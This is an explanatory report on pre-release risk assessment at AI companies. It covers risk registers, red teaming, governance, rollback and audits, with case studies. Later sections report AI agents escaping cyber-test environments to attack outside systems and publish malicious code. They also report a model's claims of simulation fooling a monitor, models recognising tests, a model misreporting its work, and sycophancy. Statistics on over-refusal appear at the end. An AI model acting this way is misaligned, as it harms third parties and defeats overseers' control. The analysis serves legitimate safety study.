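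Testers are unlikely to look for a risk that nobody has listed. In *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024) catalogued risks that teams can use as a checklist, but they warn that the catalogue is incomplete. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026*, one team working on MAI-Image-1, an image generator launched in the autumn of 2025, chose to concentrate on explicit violence, nudity and child safety. These are among the gravest risks of an image model, but tests for them would not have revealed the kind of fault that led Gemini to generate images of Black Nazi soldiers. Microsoft might have caught that kind of fault elsewhere, because its central testing platform also has benchmarks for how fairly a model represents people.

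The company then writes rules for the model's behaviour. OpenAI calls its rules the Model Spec, while Anthropic has a constitution for Claude and a usage policy for customers. Microsoft recently added a policy on sensitive interactions, which is meant to stop chatbots from acting too much like people and to keep users from becoming emotionally involved with them.

Writing rules reveals disagreements about values early. If the image team cannot agree on whether the model should draw a living president in a prison uniform, it can debate the question before release rather than after a scandal. Testers also need the rule to tell whether such a picture is a fault.

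### Automated tests and red teams

Microsoft tested MAI-Image-1 in five rounds. Testers began with the unfiltered model and found that coded or unusual requests could make it produce some harmful pictures. They then switched on software that checks both the request and the finished picture. In the third round, they ran sets of hostile requests and added detectors for borderline pictures that had got through. The fourth round used a public benchmark. Testing without filters is especially important for a company that plans to publish a model's weights, because users can remove the filters.

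The fifth round dealt with child safety. Testers found that the model sometimes drew children for prompts that didn't mention them, such as "people jumping on a trampoline". Microsoft made its filters stricter and accepted that they would block some harmless pictures. That was reasonable for this risk, but testers should also count unnecessary refusals, because they helped cause Gemini's scandal.

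Automated tests like these can find common, known faults and estimate how often they occur. They rarely find faults nobody has thought of, so companies also use red teams. Microsoft's red team carried out more than 100 operations in 2025, about one and a half times as many as the year before. Anthropic uses internal and external red teams to look for deception and for misuse such as fraud and incitement to violence. A red team can find faults that hostile users might exploit on the day a model is released, as they did with Tay, but it cannot estimate how many ordinary users will run into the same faults by accident.

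### Specialists and first users

Only specialists can spot some wrong answers. More than 250 clinicians from over two dozen countries, along with members of the public, evaluated Microsoft's Copilot Health before its release in May 2026. The product team had worried that users would leave out important details, so it designed Copilot Health to ask follow-up questions. For example, someone with calf pain might not mention a recent long flight, which raises the risk of a blood clot. Without that detail, the assistant could give advice that is correct in general but dangerous for that person.

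The developer of an image model might consult child-protection workers, historians and people who check election pictures for forgeries. These specialists can find failures that would embarrass the company before a profession whose opinion the public trusts. They cost more than automated tests, and each knows only one field.

The company next gives the model to a few users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes A/B tests, in which a small share of ChatGPT's users receive a new version and OpenAI compares their ratings and usage with everyone else's. OpenAI also planned an "alpha" phase for users who volunteer to give direct feedback.

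Small trials are good at finding confusing features, irritating refusals and uses the team never imagined. But they mostly measure whether customers like the product, so they can miss harm to other people, such as a woman whose photograph a trial user has altered. They can also miss faults that customers like, such as the flattery ChatGPT began to give them in April 2025.

### From results to a system card

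The company must then decide which results can stop the release. Until the flattering update, the tests that could block a new version of ChatGPT mostly concerned malicious users. OpenAI also tested for invented facts and deception, but used those tests more to track progress than to block releases. After the update, it promised that faults in honesty, reliability and personality would also block a release until they were resolved, including faults that testers can describe but not measure.

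This change matters more for OpenAI's reputation than most of its rules about catastrophes, because an ordinary fault in behaviour is much more likely to reach the newspapers. It also makes the release decision more subjective. A manager can easily overrule an uneasy tester when the launch is two days away and the measurements look good.

The company also reports its results in a system card. Staff who know that outsiders will read the card may take more care over a weak result, but only if they write the card before the release decision. OpenAI (2026) revised the card for GPT-6 Astra after release, adding results from updated alignment tests on 22 September and a section on a new kind of always-on agent a week later, so anyone relying on the card should check its date.

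Anthropic publishes a system card with each new family of models and a separate Risk Report every three to six months. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, explains that the Risk Reports go further than system cards by assessing the overall risk and how much Anthropic's own models add to it, and by giving the company's reasons for continuing.

### One entry in a risk register

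A company's risk register is a table that lists what could go wrong and who must deal with it. Here is one entry for the image model, with invented figures and severity scored from 0 to 100.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event | A user uploads a photograph of a real person and gets a sexualised version |
| Affected groups | People in the photographs, mostly women and girls, many of whom have never used the app |
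| Likelihood | 40 percent in the first year, without controls |
| Severity for the public | 80 |
| Severity for the company | 70 |
| Control | Refuse requests to remove clothing, and check every finished picture |
| Owner | The head of image safety |
| Launch-blocking threshold | Any success in 3,000 varied attempts by testers |

The threshold needs to state how many attempts testers must make, because "no failures found" means little without that number. If testers try n times and never succeed, they can be about 95 percent confident that the true success rate is below 3/n. After 3,000 failed attempts, that limit is 0.1 percent. If users edit 20 million photographs a month and one request in 2,000 is to undress somebody, there would be 10,000 such requests a month, and as many as 10 could succeed. If testers had stopped after 300 failed attempts, they could rule out only more than about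 100 successes a month.

Real users may succeed more often than this, because they share tricks and try again. At a success rate of 0.1 percent, a person who makes 20 independent attempts has about a 2 percent chance of getting a picture. The owner should therefore keep testing after launch with methods that users have discovered.

The register also helps the team decide what to fix first. The next table compares this entry with three others. Each score is the entry's likelihood multiplied by its severity.

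| Event | Likelihood | Severity for public / company | Public score | Company score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forged receipts and identity papers | 90% | 40 / 5 | 36 | 4.5 |
| Sexualised pictures of real people | 40% | 80 / 70 | 32 | 28 |
| Doctors almost always drawn as men | 90% | 15 / 10 | 13.5 | 9 |
| Absurd errors in historical pictures | 60% | 5 / 50 | 3 | 30 |

If the problems are ranked only by severity for the company, historical errors move from last place to first, and forgeries drop to last. Victims of a forged receipt seldom learn which model produced it, whereas anyone can share an absurd picture of a Viking. A team with time to fix two problems would work on the sexualised pictures under either ranking, but its other choice would change from forgeries to historical errors.

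It is safer to keep the company and public scores separate and let a high public score block the launch even when the company score is low. Adding them treats a point of embarrassment as equal to a point of injury. The figures are still guesses, and an owner who wants to launch on time can lower a likelihood from 40 to 20 percent without anyone being able to disprove it, so someone outside the product team should review them.

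### Who recommends and who decides

The four companies divide these jobs differently. The table shows their arrangements for severe risks, and where lesser harms get a review.

| Company | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can block or reverse | Where lesser harms get a review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a delegate | The board | Safety and behaviour tests |
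| Anthropic | Teams that assess the risks | Chief executive and responsible scaling officer (2024 policy) | The board and an independent trust, in special cases | Tests against the usage policy |
| Google | Teams that write the safety case | A governance council (2025 policy) | The same council | Content-safety and ethics reviews |
| Microsoft | Teams that assess the model | Executives in charge of AI governance | The same executives | Generative AI and Sensitive Use reviews |

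OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can recommend safeguards or further tests, but its power is limited. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's leadership appoints the group's members for a year at a time and can make decisions without it. Only the board can reverse the chief executive's decisions. However, employees can ask for a summary of the group's recommendation, so a chief executive who overrules it risks losing their confidence. OpenAI has good reason to fear this after losing several senior safety researchers.

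GovAI explains that Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve when the company's case for going ahead rests partly on how little its model adds to existing risks. The trust's members have no financial stake in the company, and the trust can appoint a majority of the board. This extra check is sensible because a company under competitive pressure can always argue that somebody else would have released a similar model.

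Google's framework for severe risks allows a general release only after a council, such as Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council, finds the written safety case adequate. Reviewers below that level can be overruled, as they reportedly were over Bard.

Microsoft has the most visible system for ordinary products. Between July 2025 and June 2026 it reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features, about ten every working day. Employees answer a few factual questions about a product, and software then assigns the relevant requirements. At that pace most reviews must be routine, so the system depends heavily on employees answering the questions correctly.

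Riskier products go to the Sensitive Uses team, which reviewed more than 450 cases in the same year. A case qualifies if foreseeable use or misuse could

- seriously affect a person's legal status or life opportunities,
- cause significant physical or psychological injury, or
- restrict human rights.

The tenant-screening assistant that invented a teacher's conviction would meet the first condition, and the photo editor would meet the second. Gemini's historical pictures would probably meet none of them. Microsoft's figures show how much it reviews but not how often a review stops something. Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech* reports that the company claims to have declined to build or deploy some applications.

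Microsoft also has a Responsible AI Council, led by its president and its chief technology officer. It holds quarterly oversight meetings, a schedule better suited to policy questions than to decisions about imminent launches.

None of the four companies' published frameworks for severe risks lists reputation as a reason to block a release. The companies consider it indirectly, through other reviews. Safety staff may object that a picture could hurt someone, policy staff that it breaks a rule about elections, and lawyers that it could lead to a lawsuit. One advantage of this is that people must identify a harm before they can stop a launch. But it may then be unclear who is responsible for a picture that would only humiliate the company, and an executive who fears bad publicity can present that fear as a concern about safety.

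### Frameworks that cover only catastrophes

OpenAI's framework defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. To meet the framework's criteria, a risk must be severe in this sense, plausible, measurable, impossible to achieve with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Grok's millions of sexualised pictures of real people would not meet these criteria, because the harm was below OpenAI's threshold for severity and software could already make fake nudes from photographs in 2021.

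OpenAI says it set a high bar for the harms its framework covers and that its other safety work addresses smaller harms. The high bar keeps attention on risks such as biological weapons, even when a product team is worried about offensive jokes. But an outsider who reads that a model "passed" the framework cannot tell from this whether it will insult customers or invent criminal records.

OpenAI also removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025, arguing that it did not meet the criteria and that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. It has since returned to part of the subject, harmful manipulation, because of legal requirements. A second document, published in May 2026 to show how OpenAI meets European and Californian rules, covers harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic likewise assesses harmful manipulation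 in the document it uses for legal compliance, but has no threshold for it in its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy.

In its entry in the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, Microsoft promises to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk under its frontier framework that it cannot sufficiently reduce. OpenAI, by contrast, says it may lower its requirements if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided that it says so publicly, that this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and that it remains more protective than the other developer.

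### What outside frameworks recommend

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023, and Microsoft organises its own process around it. The framework divides risk management into four functions: govern (assign responsibilities), map (identify risks), measure (assess them) and manage (decide what to do about them). It lists possible harms to people, organisations and wider systems such as the environment. The harms to organisations include damage to their reputation.

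NIST therefore lets a company record reputational damage next to harm to the public, but the company may then make the mistake of adding the two together. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) quotes an impact scale from an earlier version of the profile by Barrett and colleagues. The scale gives both major financial loss to an organisation and loss of life as examples of a "severe or catastrophic" effect. A board that used it carelessly could rate a quarter of poor financial results as severely as a death.

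The current profile by Barrett and colleagues adapts NIST's general advice to large AI models. They recommend that developers set limits on acceptable risk in advance and check them each time they decide whether to continue or stop. Developers should also track important risks that nobody can yet measure, which would include a chatbot's effect on lonely users. They should record which safeguards they considered and the reasons for their choices.

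*PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* comes from Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, academics and campaigners. A developer selects one of three types of model and one of four types of release, and receives a matching list of practices. Even for specialised models with open weights, which carry relatively little risk, the developer should define when it would not release a model. It should also convene reviewers from several disciplines when a use could cause injury, affect someone's life opportunities or threaten human rights. These conditions for review closely match Microsoft's triggers, but Microsoft helped to found Partnership on AI, so the match is not independent support for them.

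For specialised open models, the guidance's minimum includes a feedback channel for users and other developers. Seeking the views of people indirectly affected, such as those who appear in photographs, is only a recommendation for developers who want to do more, so a developer could meet the minimum without hearing from them.

Gipiškis and colleagues see a more basic problem with letting companies set their own limits, which is that deciding how much risk is acceptable takes moral as well as technical judgement. They argue that engineers or managers should not make the moral judgement alone. In older industries a technical standard often sets the limit. No such standard exists for how many sexualised pictures of strangers an image model may produce in a month, so the head of image safety has to choose the limit.

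### Ethics boards

A company can share such decisions with an ethics board. In *How to design an AI ethics board*, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) identify five design choices: the board's responsibilities, legal structure, membership, decision-making (including whether its decisions bind the company) and resources. They consider only how a board could reduce harm to the public, not risks to the company's reputation.

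A board could write general rules for releases, such as requiring staged access for powerful models, or review individual launches. It could also commission outside red teams and, if the company allows, delay or veto a release. Schuett and colleagues warn that a board can make matters worse if other teams rely on it and check less carefully themselves. A part-time board that reads a summary just before a launch would be a poor substitute for the testers.

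A badly designed board can also cause a scandal. Google announced an external council on AI in 2019 and shut it down a week later after protests over some of its members. In 2022, Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, announced plans for armed drones in schools without consulting its ethics board, and nine of the eleven members resigned.

The resignations show that even a board without a veto has some power. Independent members with good reputations can embarrass a company by leaving, and the company considers this when deciding whether to listen to them. The threat works only if members have little to lose by resigning and see the release plan in time to object. A binding veto is stronger, but few chief executives will give one to outsiders.

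### Widening access and preparing to take it back

After deciding to release a model, a company can still limit how many people a remaining fault affects by releasing it in stages. Microsoft gave its office agent, Copilot Cowork, to early-access customers in March 2026 and to everyone in June. Each stage can reveal problems too rare to show up in a small trial. A fault that affects one user in 100,000 will probably not appear among 1,000 testers, but would affect about 100 people in an app with 10 million users.

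Monitoring has to catch failures that users don't report. Outside researchers found that attackers could use Microsoft's Copilot to open files without leaving a trace in the usual audit log. Microsoft had a second set of records. It searched more than 90 million security logs and found no evidence that anyone had exploited the fault. Without those records, Microsoft could not have told worried customers whether anyone had.

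O'Brien and colleagues suggest banning users, capping their requests, switching off a feature such as photo editing, forbidding a type of use, or withdrawing the model completely. Having several options makes a quick response more likely, because a manager who can turn off photo editing alone does not have to choose between doing nothing and shutting down the whole app.

They divide the process into preparation, monitoring, execution and recovery. Most of the useful work happens during preparation, when the company decides what will trigger a restriction and who can order it. The image developer might let the engineer on duty switch off photo editing after three confirmed cases in a day, without waiting for the chief executive's approval. The developer should also warn business customers in their contracts that this could happen, and arrange an alternative for those who cannot do without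 the service.

Rolling back a model takes time. When OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of ChatGPT, it first changed the model's instructions late on a Sunday, which quickly reduced the problem. The full rollback began on Monday and took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to avoid causing new faults. A developer that had already deleted the old version, or moved its computers to other work, would need longer.

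O'Brien and colleagues note that fear for its reputation may also discourage a company from withdrawing a model, since doing so admits a failure and gives competitors an opportunity. Agreeing in advance on what would trigger a withdrawal helps, because the engineer on duty can then follow a rule without declaring the launch a mistake. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can no longer withdraw the model and can do little more than read public forums, notify partners and stop supporting it.

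### Government testers, European law and auditors

Government institutes test some models before release. Microsoft has agreements with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK's AI Security Institute, and Anthropic works with both as well as with METR, an independent evaluation group. Government testers can draw on knowledge about weapons and cyberattacks that a company may lack. But Microsoft's agreements emphasise national security, so testing under them is unlikely to reveal embarrassing faults such as absurd images of Vikings. Under its framework, OpenAI commits to outside testing only when it judges that a release warrants it and suitable testers are available.

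The EU's AI Act sets rules for developers of general-purpose models, and stricter rules for those whose models pose a "systemic" risk. The law presumes such a risk when training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of these models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, but they do not need the government's permission to release them. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web.

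It is less clear whether the Act covers what happens inside a laboratory before release. The Next Web reported in October that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models, after agents from both companies got out of test environments. Some lawyers argue that the Act exempts such testing as research.

In the United States, outside audits are about to become more common. According to Reuters, the White House said on 3 December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The companies must therefore choose their auditors about a month before minimum standards for internal controls are due, on 31 January 2027. The deadlines put into practice a voluntary accord that the companies signed in September.

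An auditor could check whether the image team made its 3,000 attempts, whether the head of image safety saw the results, and whether anyone relaxed the threshold the night before the launch. The auditor would find it harder to object that the threshold was too lax from the start, especially with no outside standard to cite and the company paying for the audit.

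## What pre-release assessments caught and missed

If a company runs 10,000 independent test conversations with a new chat assistant and finds no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. At 100 million conversations a day, that rate would produce 30,000 failures daily.

This is the same 3/n limit as in the image model's risk register, and statisticians call it the rule of three. It comes from the chance that n independent tests all go well, which is (1 − p)ⁿ if the assistant fails at a rate of p. Testers set this chance at 5 percent and solve for p:

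(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. To be equally confident that there would be no more than 100 failures a day, the company would need to run 3 million tests without a failure. It can run that many when software judges the answers, but not when a doctor has to read them.

The rule also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use, which is seldom true. If testers write 100 questions and reword each one 100 times, the versions of each question tend to succeed or fail together. The 10,000 tests may then provide little more information than 100 independent ones, which raises the upper limit on the failure rate to about 3 percent, or 3 million failures a day. Real users also hold longer conversations than testers do and ask about events that happened after testing ended. The software that grades the answers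 can miss failures, and a capable model may recognise a test and behave better than usual.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users or agreed with them too readily. The update also led ChatGPT to encourage users' anger and impulsive decisions. More tests of the kind OpenAI ran before the release would not have stopped the update.

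OpenAI trains a model partly by scoring its answers and adjusting it to favour the kinds that score well. The score combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and popular with users. For this update, the company added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked good by itself, but OpenAI later concluded that together they had weakened the main signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

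The updated model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. But the company judged that trial partly by the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings it had just used in training. If people enjoy flattery, both the training and the trial will reward it, so the trial was not an independent check.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they worried more about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which none of them explicitly reported. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but its launch checks did not include a test for it. The company had to weigh the unease of a few experts against favourable measurements, and it chose to launch, which it has since called the wrong decision.

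OpenAI already had a rule against this behaviour but had not checked whether the model followed it. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that the Model Spec has a whole section against sycophancy.

OpenAI said in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) called this explanation "relatively thin", but was delighted with the much fuller account OpenAI published on 2 May.

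The company promised to test for sycophancy before launches, announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations. Its system card for GPT-5, published that August, includes a sycophancy test on which the new default model scored 0.052 and GPT-4o 0.145 (lower is better). Publishing a score does not show that a bad one would have stopped the launch. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026, partly because the model misreported its own work, is better evidence that behavioural faults can now block a release.

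### Rules that allowed the harm

Meta's reviewers had approved the chatbot behaviour that caused a scandal in August 2025, when Reuters revealed an internal document of more than 200 pages setting out what the company's chatbots could say. The rules let chatbots have romantic or sensual conversations with children, produce false medical information and help users argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people, according to Dawn's republished version of the story, *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids* (2025). Meta's legal, policy and engineering teams and its chief ethicist had all approved the document, according to Fudzilla's *Meta’s AI rules allowed bots to flirt with kids* (2025).

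Meta's policy document forbade chatbots to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable, so the company had considered where the limit should be and put it in the wrong place. A tester who checked a chatbot against these rules would have marked a romantic reply to a 14-year-old as acceptable. Testing more such replies would only have confirmed that the chatbot was following the policy.

Meta's long experience of moderating users' posts on its social networks may help explain the misjudgement. Evelyn Douek, a Stanford law professor, was puzzled by some of the rules and distinguished between a platform letting a user post troubling material and producing it itself, according to a summary of Reuters' *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids* (2025). Lawyers used to deciding what a platform may tolerate could easily set too low a standard for what the company's own product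 writes.

According to Computing's *Meta’s AI guidelines allowed chatbots to engage in sexualised chats with minors*, Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and acted on the passages about children after Reuters asked about them. A spokesman called the examples erroneous and inconsistent with Meta's policies, which is hard to reconcile with the approvals. The day after the story appeared, Senator Josh Hawley ordered the company to preserve its records (*Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids*, 2025). Senator Edward Markey, who had written to Meta about its chatbots in September 2023, complained that it had changed the rules only once they became public.

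### Tests that reached outside systems

To measure how well a model can hack, testers hide a piece of data on a practice network and ask the model to break in and retrieve it. They switch off the filters that normally block such work to see what the model can do. In 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic went beyond these exercises and acted on other people's systems.

OpenAI had sealed its test environment, but its models escaped through a previously unknown flaw and broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic's test environment was connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between the company and a testing partner, Irregular, although the models had been told in their instructions that it was not. Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that three of its models had gained access to three organisations' systems. One of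 the models, Claude Mythos 5, had published harmful software that ran on 15 outside systems.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave models internet access. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* reports that agents had taken 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 test runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI found no resulting harm.

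| Date in 2026 | What became public |
|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face reports a break-in by AI agents |
| 21 July | OpenAI says its models were responsible |
| 30 July | Anthropic reports three incidents |
| 4 August | AISI reports its own incident |
| 31 August | Anthropic describes pauses and new controls |
| 9 September | Anthropic adds a fourth incident and revises its July explanation |
| 23 October | AISI and Anthropic publish separate analyses of the AISI incident |

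### Why earlier audits gave no warning

In AISI's tests, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). At that rate, ten runs under the same conditions would have had about a 90 percent chance of revealing the behaviour. The problem was that nobody had deliberately created those conditions beforehand, not a shortage of test runs. Cyber Daily reported that AISI had set up its tasks wrongly, with no apparent solution, which pushed the models towards more extreme methods. AISI had also not realised that it needed to tell models with safety training to leave real people alone.

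Anthropic's testing had a similar gap. In its September assessment, the company wrote that it had never tested a hacking exercise that had no solution within its limits and mixed signs that it was simulated with signs that it was real. The runs in its incidents also lasted about 10 to 34 hours, and Anthropic is now adapting its tests to cover tasks with thousands of steps.

The incidents at Anthropic were much rarer than those at AISI, occurring in six of the 141,006 runs the company first reviewed, or about one in 23,500. A company that reads only some of its records can easily miss something so rare. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had watched some high-risk tests as they ran, but had generally reviewed only a sample of the records afterwards. A random 10 percent sample would have had slightly less than an even chance of including any of the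 six runs.

Anthropic's earlier system cards had described milder forms of both faults it later blamed: interpreting evidence to justify carrying on, and taking harmful actions to finish a narrow task. Claude Fable 5, for example, had talked itself into fixing prices in a simulated business after calling the practice unethical.

A decision during training probably made the problem worse. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that it could not finish a task and one without. The version without the exercises did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs, and employees found that version much more usable. Anthropic released it and now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake. OpenAI had made a similar decision about GPT-4o, choosing a version people liked despite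 a weak warning that something was wrong with it.

### Searching 481 million transcripts

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to begin searching its records two days later, on 23 July. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests the same day, and by the next day it had found three incidents that its own monitoring had missed. It notified Irregular and the organisations it could reach on 27 July. It had reached two organisations by the time it published, and neither had noticed anything.

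Anthropic's search missed some records of tests that also had internet access. The company found them in August while gathering material for METR, and discovered a fourth incident, from January. The prospect of an outside investigation improved the company's search before METR reported anything.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, which included other tests, training exercises and the logs of agents working for other agents. Software flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude read those and found the same four incidents but no others as serious.

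That result is reassuring but not conclusive. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, a search that catches only 47 percent of incidents would still find all four known ones about 5 percent of the time, so finding all four does not rule out that the search misses half of incidents. Claude was also reading explanations written by other Claude models, and these can be persuasive. When Anthropic tried one of its monitors on the worst incident, the monitor flagged only about 1 percent of the model's actions, because the model had written that everything around it was simulated. With the model's reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50 percent.

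The wider investigation also changed Anthropic's explanation. In July the company had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models believed they were in a simulation. It was somewhat reassured that its newest model had stopped once it realised its target was real. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts*, still summed up the September assessment by saying that the environment "lied to the model by accident, and the model believed it".

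By then, Anthropic doubted the second half of that sentence. It had rerun Mythos 5 from various points in the record with stronger hints that the internet was real, and the model had mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. The newest model's decision to stop also looked like luck, since it stopped in only about 5.5 percent of reruns from the same point. Anthropic admitted that it should not have made such strong claims in July based only on what the models had written about their beliefs.

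This complicates the advice that companies should disclose a failure before someone else does. A company that speaks within a week has to explain events it does not yet understand, and it will naturally favour the explanation that makes it look better. Anthropic limited the damage by correcting itself. If METR had found the error first, the July statement might have looked like an attempt to mislead.

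Anthropic's newer models did better in a simulated version of the exercise. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 percent of 150 runs, compared with 31 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 percent for Claude Mythos 5.1. But whenever the newer models did harm, they had first written, correctly, that the environment was fake. AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behave better because of their training or because they notice they are being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). If noticing is the reason, a better score could make Anthropic more confident in a model that is no safer.

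### How the testers and governments responded

Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, its riskier training exercises. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) noted that OpenAI had also paused some work. Anthropic now expects testers to check that an exercise has a solution, monitor it as it runs and state its limits as instructions. An instruction such as "You should not access the internet" still applies if someone has left a connection open, when the statement "You do not have internet access" would be false. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, AISI searched about 40,000 of its past records and said it was adding live monitoring and tighter network controls.

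Governments mostly began by asking questions. The Record reported that the incidents had rattled policymakers and raised doubts about liability, disclosure and containment. METR's president testified at a US Senate subcommittee hearing on 30 September (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026). In October, the White House issued its order to disclose known incidents. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly that month.

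### What outside reviewers could see

Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" in its August report, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, gave METR's opinion of that rating. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause it, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher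 risk. They had also seen examples, left out of the public version, that made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker.

The review shows how a company can reach a plausible conclusion by an unreliable method. If models are safe because they lack ability, the next release may not be safe, and the tests might not show it. But the review also had limits. METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have redacted the review or vetoed its publication, though it did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues did not change any conclusions at Anthropic's request.

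Two weeks later METR had much better access for a study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but it could publish less of what it saw. METR could still tell readers, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from other developers. Outsiders may have to choose between an auditor who sees little but can publish all of it and one who sees a lot but asks them to trust its conclusions.

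Anthropic's August report also revealed a failure that tests of the model would not have caught. From May 2025 to April 2026, its filters against biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rated and talked to its models. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the filters and the logs that would have shown the problem. Nobody noticed for 11 months, though the filters may well have passed every accuracy test.

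### Failures that testing prevented

Pre-release checks also caught problems, though few of these attracted much attention. In February 2026 Anthropic discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview. The model had started writing notes to a nonexistent reviewer, and was adding needless caveats to its answers because a reward meant to encourage honesty favoured them. In April the company froze changes to its training exercises for about a month and flagged more than 10 percent of the exercises for faults, such as tasks that a model could complete only by cheating. Microsoft found that its image model drew children without being asked to, and OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra.

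The harm that a pre-release test prevents is hard to measure because it never occurs. The company knows that the test went badly, but not how many users would have met the fault or whether the press would have reported it. Fixing the fault also removes the evidence that it mattered, so a manager may start to wonder whether the test was worth its cost. Outsiders know even less because they see only the failures that became public, and they cannot work out from those what share of faults testing catches.

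To estimate how much its checks helped, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 exercises that the checks had flagged as open to cheating. In a simplified simulation of the attack on Hugging Face, this model carried out the attack in 38 percent of runs, while none of eight ordinary Claude models did so in any run.

The comparison suggests that removing bad exercises prevents serious misbehaviour, but it probably overstates the benefit, because a company without such checks would not train only on the worst exercises. Anthropic's error range for the 38 percent figure is consistent with about 50 runs. If each ordinary model also had 50 runs, the true attack rate for any one of them could be as high as 6 percent, by the rule of three.

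### The cost of refusing too much

A model's measured rate of needless refusals depends heavily on which questions testers ask. In 2023, Röttger and colleagues created XSTest, a test set with 250 harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill (stop) a Python process on a computer. Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 38 percent of them. In May 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 refused only about 0.07 percent of harmless requests in the company's own, more ordinary test. At 100 million conversations a day, that rate would still mean 70,000 needless refusals.

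Security work is interrupted much more often. In 2026 Anthropic tested the hacking filters of three of its public models on the records of its incidents. All the filters triggered near the start, on the instructions, probably because these described a hacking exercise. Students and professionals use such exercises to learn computer security, and the filters would presumably stop many of these exercises before they began. Anthropic does not use these filters in its own hacking tests because they flag too much.

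A filter for rare dangers can be very accurate by most standards and still annoy many innocent people, because harmless requests far outnumber harmful ones. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a filter catches 95 percent of harmful requests while wrongly blocking 0.1 percent of harmless ones. Out of 100 million requests, it blocks 9,500 harmful ones and about 100,000 harmless ones, so more than nine in ten blocked requests are harmless.

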